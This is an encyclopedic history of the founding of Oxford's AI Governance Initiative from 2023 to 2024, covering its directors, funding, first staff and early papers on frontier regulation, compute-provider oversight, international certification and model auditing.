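# The founding of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2023 to 2024

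## AI governance research at Oxford before September 2023

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) is a research programme at the University of Oxford. Its co-directors are Robert Trager, a scholar of international relations, and Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning. Osborne appears as Michael Osborne on pages and papers from before 2026. The Oxford Martin School announced the initiative on 4 September 2023 in *New programmes to focus on challenges of Net Zero*. The school is a university body that funds and houses research programmes spanning several departments.

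AI governance means the rules, institutions and practices that steer how people build and use AI. Examples include laws that make companies test their models, treaties, and companies' own policies on what they will release. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford, groups most of its research under four questions: how developers can make responsible decisions about general-purpose AI, how governments can regulate developers and users, how international coordination can reduce risk, and how decisions about access to compute (the computing power needed to train or run a model) affect the outcome. Researchers study compute because control over the hardware might give governments a way to influence the AI that runs on it.

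Much of this work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model that was at the frontier in early 2023 is well behind it now, so a rule for frontier AI has to work for models that nobody has built yet.

### How the Oxford Martin School chooses its programmes

James Martin, a writer on technology, made the School possible in the mid-2000s by giving Oxford what was then the largest donation in its history. The School runs open competitions with deliberately loose themes, or none, and lets Oxford academics propose both the problem and the team. Most funders of research aimed at solutions instead name a problem, often hint at the kind of answer they want, and invite bids, as the School's research manager Adlen explained in *The Oxford Martin School* (2019). By 2019 the School had founded more than 60 programmes through its competitions, was still supporting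 about 30 of them, and had raised and invested over £70 million.

The Oxford Martin School's *Research funding* (2023), a call for the round after AIGI's launch, describes how the School chooses which research to fund. Applicants first submit a proposal of at most two pages. The School's Management Committee then draws up a shortlist and asks for full proposals, and the winners can start work in the autumn, about eight months after the first deadline. The committee judges proposals on scale, excellence, impact and additionality. The first two are criteria any large funder would use. For impact, applicants must explain how their work will make a "major positive difference" outside academia. For additionality, they must explain why the School should pay for the work when another funder might, since it wants risky ideas that the research councils would be unlikely to fund.

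A programme in that round could get up to £1 million. Past programmes had run for between one and five years, and applicants had to explain how theirs would continue after the School's funding ended. The School preferred lead directors to spend about a fifth of their time on the programme. TORCH's *A Call for Expressions of Interest* (2018), a notice for Oxford's humanities scholars, put the number of full proposals at the last stage at about eight, with three or four likely to win.

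Programmes usually had directors from more than one department. The Oxford Martin School's 2026 call, *Opportunities for research funding*, now requires at least two applicants from different departments. The School offers start-up money, a building, and some help with fundraising and publicity. Adlen writes that it likes to move first and that some of its programmes have grown into independent institutes.

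### The Future of Humanity Institute and GovAI

One of the first projects the School backed was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, initially for three years. FHI's first web page described it as part of the James Martin School for the 21st Century, as the Oxford Martin School was then called. FHI also belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its hiring and accounts. AI barely figured in its original plans. Three of its four initial research programmes dealt with global catastrophes and human enhancement, and the fourth mentioned AI as an example of a radical technology, alongside molecular manufacturing.

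The School's money kept the institute going for its first decade. Sandberg, one of FHI's senior researchers, counts £1.3 million from the School between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014 in his history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He puts the School's share of FHI's funding up to 2016 at 60%. In the early years this paid for three researchers besides Bostrom. FHI turned to AI almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks, the dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest until it became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller. Outside money followed, though the School still called itself FHI's parent organisation in December 2015 (Oxford Martin School, *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence*, 2015).

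Governance research grew out of earlier work on technical safety. Sandberg recalls that people at FHI came to doubt that a technical solution would be enough, because someone would still have to get safe methods adopted. Allan Dafoe, who worked on the international politics of AI, joined from Yale in 2017 and set up the Governance of AI Program, which became GovAI the next year. Yale had had a research group on the global politics of AI since 2016, and GovAI counts that group as a forerunner.

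In 2018, Open Philanthropy, an American funder that had already backed Dafoe's work while he was at Yale, recommended a gift of £323,646 to Oxford for research led by Dafoe on the global politics of advanced AI. The gift was much smaller than the £13.3 million Open Philanthropy granted FHI as a whole that year, but it was specifically for governance research.

Dafoe's 2018 research agenda listed questions for the new field, and the group went on to study a wide range of topics. Jeffrey Ding wrote a report on China's AI capabilities that disputed common American beliefs about the race between the two countries. Cullen O'Keefe and others proposed a "windfall clause" to spread the benefits of advanced AI across humanity rather than leave them all to private companies. Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe studied the attempts between 1944 and 1951 to put nuclear weapons under international control. They found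 that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology is frightening enough, but that this support can be shallow and cynical.

GovAI grew into FHI's largest team and then left the university in 2021. The EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* dates the departure to June. Sandberg, who worked at FHI and warns that his history is not unbiased, attributes the departure to bureaucratic restrictions from the Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020. A more immediate cause was Dafoe's chance of a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The university would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's standing as an Oxford centre depended on his university post.

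These explanations are broadly compatible, since the job offer forced a decision and the paperwork made independence look attractive. Garfinkel, who took over as acting director, reported after the move that GovAI had more freedom in hiring and fundraising and had raised $3.8 million for the coming years. GovAI continued to bring young researchers to the city of Oxford for three-month fellowships. FHI, which closed in April 2024, lost its biggest group when GovAI left.

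### Maike Osborne and the 47% study

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *About* page, few centres worldwide work on both the technical and policy sides of AI governance. Osborne covers the technical side. She specialises in Bayesian machine learning, a family of methods that track how uncertain a prediction is. Her algorithms have helped astronomers find distant planets and self-driving cars detect map changes caused by roadworks. Exeter College, where she is a fellow, also lists pigeon navigation among their applications.

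She is best known, though, for a paper about jobs. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated how likely it was that computers could take over each of 702 occupations in the United States. Carl Benedikt Frey is an economist, and the method was Osborne's. The University of Oxford's *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects* sets out the steps:

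1. With advice from AI experts, they labelled 70 occupations as either automatable or not.
2. They described each occupation by how far it relied on nine skills, such as manual dexterity, social perceptiveness and originality, using US government data.
3. They trained a Gaussian process classifier on the 70. This is a statistical model that copes with small samples and gives a probability in place of a flat yes or no.
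4. They ran the classifier on the full list and added up the jobs in the occupations that came out at high risk.

The classifier put about 47% of US employment at risk. The estimated risk was lower for well-paid and well-educated workers. Because the method treated the experts' labels as uncertain, the classifier could overturn them. For example, the experts had labelled waiters and waitresses as safe, but the classifier put them at risk.

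Frey and Osborne's 47% is an estimate of what engineers could plausibly automate, not a forecast of job losses. They acknowledged that they could not capture everything that goes into a firm's decision to automate. When they hid some of the experts' 70 labels, the classifier predicted them accurately, but as the university concedes in its account, this shows only that the results are internally consistent. If the experts were wrong about what machines could do, the error would affect all 702 estimates. Economists at the OECD later repeated the exercise for individual jobs instead of whole occupations, and a study for the German labour ministry looked at what individual employees actually do.

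Governments still used the figures. President Obama's economic advisers matched the risk scores to wages, and a British review of working practices under Theresa May cited the paper. In 2016, seven years before AIGI, Osborne gave evidence on AI policy to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which later recommended a standing commission on the social, ethical and legal implications of AI. Osborne's influence on that recommendation is hard to judge, because the university wrote its account for a national assessment of research impact and had a strong incentive to overstate it.

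The study most likely came out of the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, where Frey was working when the paper came out. The Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology* lists the study among the programme's research, and Frey and Osborne thank the programme and Oxford's engineering department for hosting a workshop on machines and employment. Bostrom directed the programme from 2011 to 2014, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*, which lists no post in the Oxford Martin Programme on Technology and Employment. The cover on a later copy names the employment programme as publisher, but the paper is dated 17 September 2013, and Osborne joined that programme only in January 2015, according to the School's *Professor Maike Osborne*. The present cover was probably added after the work had moved there.

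The Future Technology programme also channelled the School's second round of funding to FHI, so Osborne was close to Bostrom's circle a decade before she helped to found AIGI. She and Frey thank Bostrom, Sandberg and several of their colleagues for suggestions. Sandberg counts her among the FHI staff who spoke to Parliament, although her post was in engineering.

Frey and Osborne's paper led to a longer programme on the future of work, supported by the bank Citi, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Long Read* (2019). Ten years after the paper, they returned to the question. By then, according to the summary on the School's *Agentic inequality* page, they thought generative AI had widened the scope for automation and would also make many jobs easier for people with lower skills.

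### Robert Trager's route from diplomacy to AI

Trager studied diplomacy, and in particular how states form beliefs about the intentions of other states, in the words of *Robert Trager*, a profile from IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict. He has also worked on coercion and international terrorism. A government planning an attack and a government planning nothing have reason to offer the same assurances, so it is not obvious why states should learn anything from diplomatic talk. AI raises the same difficulty, because states that agree to hold back a dangerous technology each need some reason to believe that the others are doing so.

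According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *Robert Trager*, he has held a faculty post at Yale, a fellowship at Harvard and a professorship in political science at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He was also assistant director for research at the Burkle Center for International Relations from 2017 to 2021. His link to the Oxford group dates back at least to May 2021, the month before GovAI left the university, when he, Dafoe and R. Daniel Bressler published a paper on the balance between attack and defence. Its title suggests that, unexpectedly, welfare can improve when the attacker has the advantage.

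Robert Trager seems to have moved to Oxford in 2023, within months of AIGI's launch. OxTalks' *Robert Trager*, an entry in the university's lecture listings, places him at UCLA on 26 January 2023, when he spoke at Oxford with Chris Morris on international approaches to governing powerful technologies, though affiliations in such listings can be out of date. At Oxford he became a senior research fellow at the Blavatnik School of Government, so the new programme had directors from two quite different parts of the university. GovAI's *Team* page also lists him as the group's international governance lead, so through him AIGI has a direct tie to GovAI, which had left Oxford two years earlier.

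### Spring and summer 2023

Governments had used Osborne's figures on jobs, and Parliament had heard from FHI's researchers, well before 2023, but that year more policymakers began to worry about the risks of advanced AI itself. In the spring the chiefs of the main AI companies signed a public warning that the technology might one day endanger humanity's survival. The European Union was still working on its AI Act, and the treatment of general-purpose models became a late point of dispute. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Trager and several GovAI researchers wrote with others that summer, was one of the first thorough cases for regulating the most capable models. By 26 July the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had cited it in testimony to the US Senate. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) describes policymakers who had woken up "quite abruptly", felt pressure to act, and did not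 know what to do. It says that the options were unclear, concrete proposals were scarce, and governments were struggling to hire or train people who understood the subject. GovAI supplies both proposals and people, so it had an interest in saying this, but governments acted in ways that fit its account. By the end of the year Britain had held the first global AI Safety Summit and opened the first national AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, and it had borrowed GovAI staff to help with the work.

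## The launch, the first staff and the research agenda

The Oxford Martin School announced AIGI as one of three new programmes on 4 September 2023, two months before Britain's AI Safety Summit. The other two were on recovering critical metals from volcanic plumes and on the local, national and global rules needed to meet the goals of the Paris Agreement on climate change. AIGI's job was to anticipate the risks of AI and help decision-makers develop national and international regulation that would reduce the harms and keep the benefits. Charles Godfray, the School's director, said it was acting then because dramatic recent advances in AI were challenging existing governance mechanisms.

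No source gives a start date before September 2023. The School was still calling AIGI "recently formed" later that month, and the affiliations on Trager's papers fit this. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), from August, lists him at GovAI and the Blavatnik School of Government. *Structured Access for Third Party Research* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), an October paper on outside researchers' access to AI models, lists AIGI as his first affiliation. The planning must have begun earlier. If AIGI followed the eight-month timetable of the School's next funding round, Trager and Osborne applied around January 2023, before that spring's public warnings about AI and while Trager was probably still at UCLA.

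The founding budget is also unknown. The School gave no figure in the announcement or in the job advertisements that followed. The £1 million limit in the next round suggests the likely scale. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025) records £4,251,555 over four years, which Open Philanthropy recommended in March 2025. That money was for a new technical programme within AIGI, so it doesn't show what the School spent at the start.

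Trager and Osborne have led AIGI together since it began, although some pages, including GovAI's staff list of May 2024 and AIGI's own home page, call Trager simply "Director". The Oxford Martin School's first job advertisements called him "Co-Director", as does his biography on AIGI's website. The shorter title seems to be loose usage rather than a change of rank, since the School was still calling Osborne co-director in 2026. Trager seems to have handled more of the daily business, at least at first, since the programme manager was to report to him and the School asked people interested in either advertised job to contact him.

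### The first job advertisements

The School wanted a programme manager and one or two postdoctoral researchers, all full time and on three-year contracts. Applications for the manager's job opened on 25 September 2023, and both searches closed on 23 October.

The manager would run almost everything except the research. The Oxford Martin School's *Programme Manager, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative* lists duties including events, visitors, finance, the website, social media and a newsletter. The manager would also seek funding by watching for government calls for proposals, helping to write bids and dealing with funders. The School's support for its programmes is temporary, so AIGI had to start looking for its next funders almost at once.

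The School asked for researchers who had, or had nearly finished, a doctorate in a subject such as political science, computer science, engineering, law or policy. Osborne (2023), in *Postdoctoral post in AI Governance at the University of Oxford*, advertised the vacancy to a machine learning mailing list on 26 September, with pay of £36,024 to £44,263 a year. At those rates, two researchers would cost about £216,000 to £266,000 in salaries over three years, before pensions and overheads. AIGI was starting small compared with GovAI, which spent $3.9 million in 2023 and had a team of 25 by May 2024.

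According to the Oxford Martin School's *Postdoctoral Researcher, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative*, the new researchers would agree on their projects with the rest of the team, based on AIGI's needs and their own expertise. Besides research, the School wanted AIGI to run education campaigns for decision-makers and train future leaders in technology governance. This was a lot of work for two directors with other university jobs and at most three employees.

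### The five research questions

The postdoctoral advertisement listed five topics, each with a question attached.

**Frontier AI regulation.** This topic covers how to regulate the most capable models, within countries and between them. The options range from voluntary promises by companies to a requirement that they hold a government licence. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Trager had helped to write that summer, treated self-regulation as an important first step but argued that governments would have to create standards and make companies comply. A regulator that waits for visible harm may act too late, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and it is hard to prevent misuse of a model after its release or to stop its abilities from spreading.

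**Technical governance** is the study of which tools from machine learning, computing hardware and cryptography could help regulators check that companies obey the rules, or help states check that others are keeping to a treaty. If a law required companies to report very large training runs, for example, a regulator that relied on the companies' own reports could easily miss one. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include both AIGI directors, suggested asking the firms that rent out computing power. These firms already hold billing records and basic data on how customers use their hardware, which could probably show whether a customer is training a frontier model and how much compute it has used. But they can't check what data the model is being trained on unless they can see the customer's code and data.

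**International governance.** This part of the agenda covered which norms and institutions could reduce risks across borders. The School's examples were standard-setting, monitoring, joint research and arms control. Harm from AI crosses borders easily, but a country with strict rules may lose business to one with lax rules. Trager and colleagues had proposed certifying whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies. An international body would check whether a country's own oversight met a common standard, and the country would police its companies.

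AI auditing raises the question of who should decide which outsiders get access to a model, and how. In 2023 companies mostly offered their leading models through online interfaces. This made misuse easier to prevent, but outside testers could only send a model questions and could not look inside it. Other industries divide auditing work differently. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes and found that public bodies design aircraft audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only supervise the auditors.

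**AI industry cooperation** concerns how AI firms can work together for the public benefit. A company that stops risky work alone may lose ground to its rivals. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI proposed "coordinated pausing", in which several developers would stop certain work when tests found dangerous abilities in a model. Competition law is an obstacle because an agreement between rivals to hold back their products can look like a cartel.

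Apart from the one on technical tools, the advertisement's questions were mostly about institutions and were close to what GovAI was already studying. Trager had worked on most of them there. None of the questions was about jobs, the subject of Osborne's best-known work.

### How the agenda changed by December 2024

Fifteen months later, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Welcome to the AIGI Year-End Newsletter* (2024) listed five "key research areas". Frontier regulation, technical governance and international governance remained, while AI governance in China and the social impact of emerging technologies had replaced auditing and industry cooperation.

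AIGI was still working on auditing. The newsletter lists the paper by Stein and colleagues under technical governance, along with AIGI's work on how much access evaluators need to a model. No category as obviously replaced industry cooperation. AIGI and Yale Law School had hosted a Track II dialogue (unofficial talks, usually between people who don't formally represent their governments) for technology companies from the United States, Britain and China, but the subject was regulation, not what the companies might agree among themselves.

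The new areas suited the people AIGI had by then. Osborne had studied automation and jobs for a decade, and Nikki Sun, the programme manager, had researched AI and labour in China. AIGI may have added the areas because of this expertise, though it didn't give a reason. Some of the change may also be only in the labels, because the School's 2023 list gave applicants examples of topics, while AIGI's 2024 list sorted nine finished reports.

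Technical governance changed the most. In 2023 the School had asked mainly about tools for checking compliance. The Initiative's *Technical AI Governance* later defined the field more broadly, as technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. This includes auditing, as well as working out where rules are needed and which of the available options would work.

By the end of 2024, AIGI expected to fund seven DPhils (Oxford's PhDs) a year from autumn 2025. It also argued that governments, companies and philanthropists were spending too little on technical governance. That may well have been true, but AIGI stood to benefit from saying so, since Open Philanthropy's grant for this kind of work came three months later.

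### The first staff and affiliates

Sun and Marta Ziosi, a postdoctoral researcher, were AIGI's first known employees apart from its directors. They probably filled the 2023 vacancies, since their job titles match, but neither woman's biography gives a start date.

Sun covered Chinese technology and politics as a journalist in Hong Kong, then worked as a researcher at Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, before coming to Oxford, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nikki Sun*. She was at AIGI by 25 March 2024, when she organised a seminar there, according to OxTalks' *Nikki Sun*.

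Ziosi came from the university's Oxford Internet Institute, where she had studied algorithmic bias and AI policy as a doctoral student. She had also worked for the European Commission and The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Marta Ziosi* lists her subject as standards for frontier AI. She is the only postdoctoral researcher in the December 2024 newsletter, so the School may have hired one person rather than two.

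Most of the early affiliates came from GovAI. Ben Bucknall, Claire Dennis and Leonie Koessler held one-year visiting positions there as Research Scholars. GovAI probably paid their salaries, in which case AIGI got their work without paying for it.

Bucknall had trained in mathematics and computational science. During a GovAI fellowship, he wrote the paper on model access with Trager, who suggested the idea and supervised him. He later began a DPhil in engineering at Oxford, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Ben Bucknall*. Dennis had been an American diplomat and a consultant in the office of the UN Secretary-General. The Oxford Martin School lists both as affiliates of AIGI (*Ben Bucknall*; *Claire Dennis*).

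It is less clear whether the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) employed Koessler, a lawyer who had worked for the German government. Its page *Leonie Koessler* has "Research Affiliate" under her name but "Predoctoral Researcher" in the text, which would normally mean a job. AIGI called her an affiliate in its newsletter, and GovAI listed her among its own scholars in May 2024, so she was probably not on AIGI's payroll.

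Ben Harack, one of Trager's co-authors on international governance, is the earliest affiliate whose link to AIGI can be firmly dated. He signed his slides of 19 March 2024, *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024), as a "DPhil Affiliate" of AIGI while studying international relations at Oxford.

It is hard to confirm that Merlin Stein was an affiliate of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI). The auditing paper of July 2024 lists Stein's affiliation as the University of Oxford, with an email address at the Blavatnik School. AIGI described the paper as the work of "our researchers", but Trager was also an author, so the phrase may not have included Stein. By April 2026, AIGI listed two of Stein's co-authors, Milan Gandhi and Amin Oueslati, as research affiliates, but not Stein.

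| Person | Position at AIGI | There by | Post at GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikki Sun | Employee | March 2024 | None known |
| Marta Ziosi | Employee | October 2024 | None known |
| Ben Harack | Affiliate | March 2024 | None known |
| Ben Bucknall | Affiliate | Unknown | Research Scholar |
| Claire Dennis | Affiliate | December 2024 | Research Scholar |
| Leonie Koessler | Probably affiliate | December 2024 | Research Scholar |
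| Merlin Stein | Unconfirmed | Unknown | None known |

These are the earliest dates on which each person is known to have been at AIGI, and some people probably arrived months earlier. None is known to have worked at FHI, which was still open when AIGI began hiring.

Trager was the main link to GovAI. He kept his post there after AIGI's launch, and enquiries about the postdoctoral job went to his GovAI email address. In May 2024, GovAI counted him among its core researchers, a group that included academics who worked closely with the team but were not employees. He was probably one of these, since he also held posts at Oxford.

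### The first public event

Trager spoke at All Souls College on the geopolitics of advanced AI on 17 October 2023, but OxTalks' *Dr Robert Trager* doesn't present the talk as an AIGI event. AIGI's first public event seems to have been on 14 February 2024, when Lisa Monaco, the US Deputy Attorney General, spoke at the School. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The promise and peril of AI in criminal justice* (2024) advertised an hour-long event, in person and online, on the Justice Department's own use of AI and how AI could help criminals and hostile states, for instance to interfere in elections.

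Monaco used the talk to launch Justice AI, a project in which the department would consult civil society, academics, scientists and industry on how AI would affect its work, according to the Oxford Martin School's *US Deputy Attorney General launches AI criminal justice initiative* (2024). She was a striking guest for a five-month-old programme, though criminal justice was not one of its five research questions. In *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks*, she thanked Trager for hosting and noted that he couldn't attend. Sam Daws, from Oxford's politics department, and Aaron Maniam, from the Blavatnik School, joined the panel after the speech.

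The seminar Sun organised in March was closer to the agenda in the job advertisements. Michael Cohen, from the University of California, Berkeley, spoke on regulating advanced AI systems, and Trager hosted.

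## The first publications, 2023 to 2024

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* was probably the first paper to list AIGI as an author affiliation. Bucknall and Trager published it on 27 October 2023, less than eight weeks after the launch. Bucknall wrote it as a GovAI fellow, so the paper is at least as much GovAI's as AIGI's.

The publication list of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also includes two older papers. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, is from July 2023 and lists Trager's affiliations as the Blavatnik School and GovAI. The status of the other, the paper on certifying jurisdictions, is less clear. AIGI dates it to 4 September 2023, the day of the launch, but Trager and colleagues had put it online on 29 August, and their revised version of 11 September still doesn't mention AIGI. *Open Problems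 in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites it as an AIGI technical report from August 2023. There may have been a separate AIGI edition, or AIGI may have adopted the paper by then.

AIGI lists six papers up to March 2024, five of which GovAI also lists as its own. The later papers of 2024 had a wider range of partners. Trager was the only AIGI author of *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024). Six organisations, including GovAI and the Oxford Martin School, produced the Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*. It starts from the view that cooperation between countries is costly and that many AI issues don't need it. AIGI's list for late 2024 also includes papers on insurance against AI risks, a planned British law on frontier AI, and the role in governance of countries outside the main AI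 powers.

The jurisdiction paper set out the most ambitious plan of the early papers. Trager and colleagues modelled their certifying body, the International AI Organization, partly on the UN bodies for civil aviation and shipping. Members could ban imports of any goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell that country specialised chips. Even a government that cared little about AI risk would have a reason to join, because its exporters would otherwise lose customers. The import ban looks hard to enforce, since a customs officer can't tell from a product which AI systems helped to design it. As of late 2026, governments don't seem to have set up anything like this organisation.

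### Governing Through the Cloud

*Governing Through the Cloud*, from March 2024, proposes that compute providers, the firms that rent out computing power, help enforce rules for frontier AI. Heim and colleagues compare them to banks. Governments rely on banks to monitor payments, requiring them to check who their customers are, keep records, and report or block suspicious transfers.

Compute providers suit this role because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, usually in one place, and few firms can afford to build such a facility. Each provider typically serves several AI companies. A regulator would therefore deal with a handful of firms, far fewer than there are banks.

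Trager and Osborne both gave AIGI as an affiliation. They count as primary authors, but they come sixth and seventh among eight names listed roughly in order of contribution. Heim, the lead author, was at GovAI. AIGI later called the approach "novel", which slightly overstates its originality, since Janet Egan and Heim had proposed identity checks by compute providers in a GovAI paper the year before. The new material was mostly an account of how the checks would work.

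Heim and colleagues give providers four roles:

| Role | What the provider does | How feasible it was in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protects models and data from theft | Good enough against opportunists, but not against state-backed hackers |
| Record keeping | Keeps data on who uses how much compute | Providers already did this |
| Verification | Checks customers' identities and what they are running | Likely feasible for identity, type of job and amount of compute, but not for the code or data used |
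| Enforcement | Limits or cuts off a customer's access | Easy for a whole account, but not yet possible for one particular model |

The amount of compute matters because President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. To estimate a customer's total, a provider multiplies the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed the customer achieves (the utilisation), and the running time.

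Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieves 40% utilisation:

- 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second
- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days

The provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how many hours because it bills for them. If the customer has had the chips for only two months, the provider can rule out a reportable run from these figures alone, since the run would take 116 days even at full speed. Heim and colleagues give the example of 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. Their chip count seems too high, because about 38,000 chips would be enough at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Very few customers rent on either scale.

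Billing records only give an upper limit on the size of a training run. A customer with enough compute for one huge run might have used it for fifty small ones, or to serve a finished model to the public. A provider can tell these apart by looking at how the machines behave. In a large training run, thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet. Researchers have used this kind of data to train classifiers, which sorted AI jobs by model type with 95% accuracy. But they mostly ran the jobs themselves, under tidier conditions than those in a commercial data centre, and Heim and colleagues concede that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

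The paper's main proposal for protecting privacy is to keep the scheme small. Providers would check only customers with enough chips to build or run a frontier model, nearly all of them large companies, and would not inspect those customers' code or training data. In many cases the provider would keep the records itself and hand them over only if it suspected a violation or the law required it.

States could still abuse the scheme. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services, and in 2022 the US government ordered Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will help. It can use a sealed-off area on some chips to confirm one fact about a job, such as whether the customer ran a required safety test, without revealing anything else. In 2024 nobody had fully tested this for AI training in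 real data centres.

A customer could evade oversight by splitting a training run between several providers so that each sees only a harmless part. Heim and colleagues want providers to share some data with each other, and to monitor how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total. They also argue that a well-placed threshold makes splitting impractical. If the threshold is just above today's largest models, and the next generation needs ten times as much compute, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay under it everywhere. This wouldn't stop a developer that wants to go only slightly over the threshold, because it would need only two providers.

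The harder problem is that some leading AI companies own their data centres or have close ties to the firm that owns them. Google, for example, would be checking itself. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower protections, direct inspections and rules to keep providers independent of their customers, but the government would then be doing much of the checking that the intermediary was supposed to do.

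President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which ended the American scheme that Heim and colleagues wanted to build on. AIGI has kept working on the technical side, and in April 2026 it published a paper on fingerprinting all the data that enters and leaves an AI cluster.

### The Seoul proposal

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Trager called for an international reporting regime covering both AI developers and compute providers, so that governments could spot when a company splits its training run across a border. One country's reporting rules can't catch this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024) describes the speech.

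Trager acknowledged two difficulties. Providers' customers want confidentiality, so providers should report only metadata (facts about a job, such as its size) where possible. Providers could build on the ways they already have to detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. Countries also have national security concerns, and Trager accepted that the regime might need exceptions for these. That could be a large concession, because a rival government would most want to know about secret military projects.

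Later that month Trager moderated a day of talks on AI governance in Geneva that AIGI had helped the UN's telecommunications agency plan. No international reporting regime seems to have followed by late 2026. AIGI moved on to the more basic question of how states could check each other's compliance at all. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance*, from July 2025, examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics.

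### Open problems in technical AI governance

AIGI treats *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, from July 2024, as its agenda-setting paper for the field. Bucknall and Anka Reuel of Stanford led its roughly 30 authors, who included Trager and came from many institutions, so this paper too was only partly AIGI's work.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes three uses for technical AI governance, all of which the 10²⁶ threshold can illustrate. Researchers can study which abilities appear in models of that size to see whether a rule is needed, estimate how easily a company could get around the rule, and build a classifier to detect companies that do.

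*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* sorts its problems by target, the part of AI to be governed, and by capacity, what the person governing needs to be able to do. The targets are data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. The capacities are assessment, access, verification, security, turning broad principles into workable standards, and monitoring the whole AI industry. The cloud paper's method for measuring a training run falls under verification of compute.

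Data is harder to verify. Executive Order 14110 had special reporting rules for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. If a company declared that its model wasn't one of these, a regulator would have needed a way to check the training data.

1. The regulator could inspect the training data, but the company would have to hand over some of its most valuable secrets.
2. The company could save snapshots of the model during training, and the regulator could repeat a few stretches to see whether the declared data really turns one snapshot into the next. Researchers proposed a method for verifying training data in 2023, but it still requires the company to share sensitive data.
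3. The company could train on chips with a sealed-off area, which would confirm what data went in and reveal nothing else. The regulator then has to trust the chips, and this approach was still at an early stage.

It is also harder to prove that a company didn't train on a dataset than that it did. One record is enough to prove that the dataset was used, but to prove that it wasn't, the company has to account for all of the training, including any extra training after the last snapshot.

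The term has spread beyond Oxford. MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, now describes its work as technical AI governance research. In June 2026 it published methods for verifying restrictions on AI research under an international ban on frontier work. Such a ban would be much more drastic than anything AIGI proposed in 2024.

### Who tests the models

Bucknall and Trager reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers to find out what access outside researchers need. They sorted access into five kinds: asking the model questions, fine-tuning it (giving it further training), inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and getting background information, such as what data it learned from.

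In most safety tests at the time, researchers were studying how a model behaved, so they needed only to ask it questions, preferably after some fine-tuning. Explaining why it behaved that way often required access to its internals. Some researchers had dropped projects because they couldn't get suitable access to the most capable models. Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build a "research API" that would let trusted researchers fine-tune models, see the probabilities behind each answer, compare related models of different sizes, and keep using an old version after a new one came out. Researchers need old versions because they can't repeat an experiment on a model that the company has withdrawn.

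*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations and Audits?*, which is not on AIGI's list of publications, addressed whether governments or private firms should do the testing. Stein and colleagues divided auditing into three steps: designing the audit, collecting the evidence, and judging that evidence. They also separated audits of a company's governance, its security, and the model itself. A government could then decide who does each step of each type of audit, rather than choosing an all-public or all-private system.

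Stein and colleagues recommended that public bodies take a direct part in the model tests that matter most for safety, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Their reasons were that the information is sensitive, mistakes could do great harm, and a company's claims are expensive to check. Private auditors could handle governance, security and simpler question-and-answer tests under public supervision. They estimated that a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public staff for this work, as in nuclear safety.

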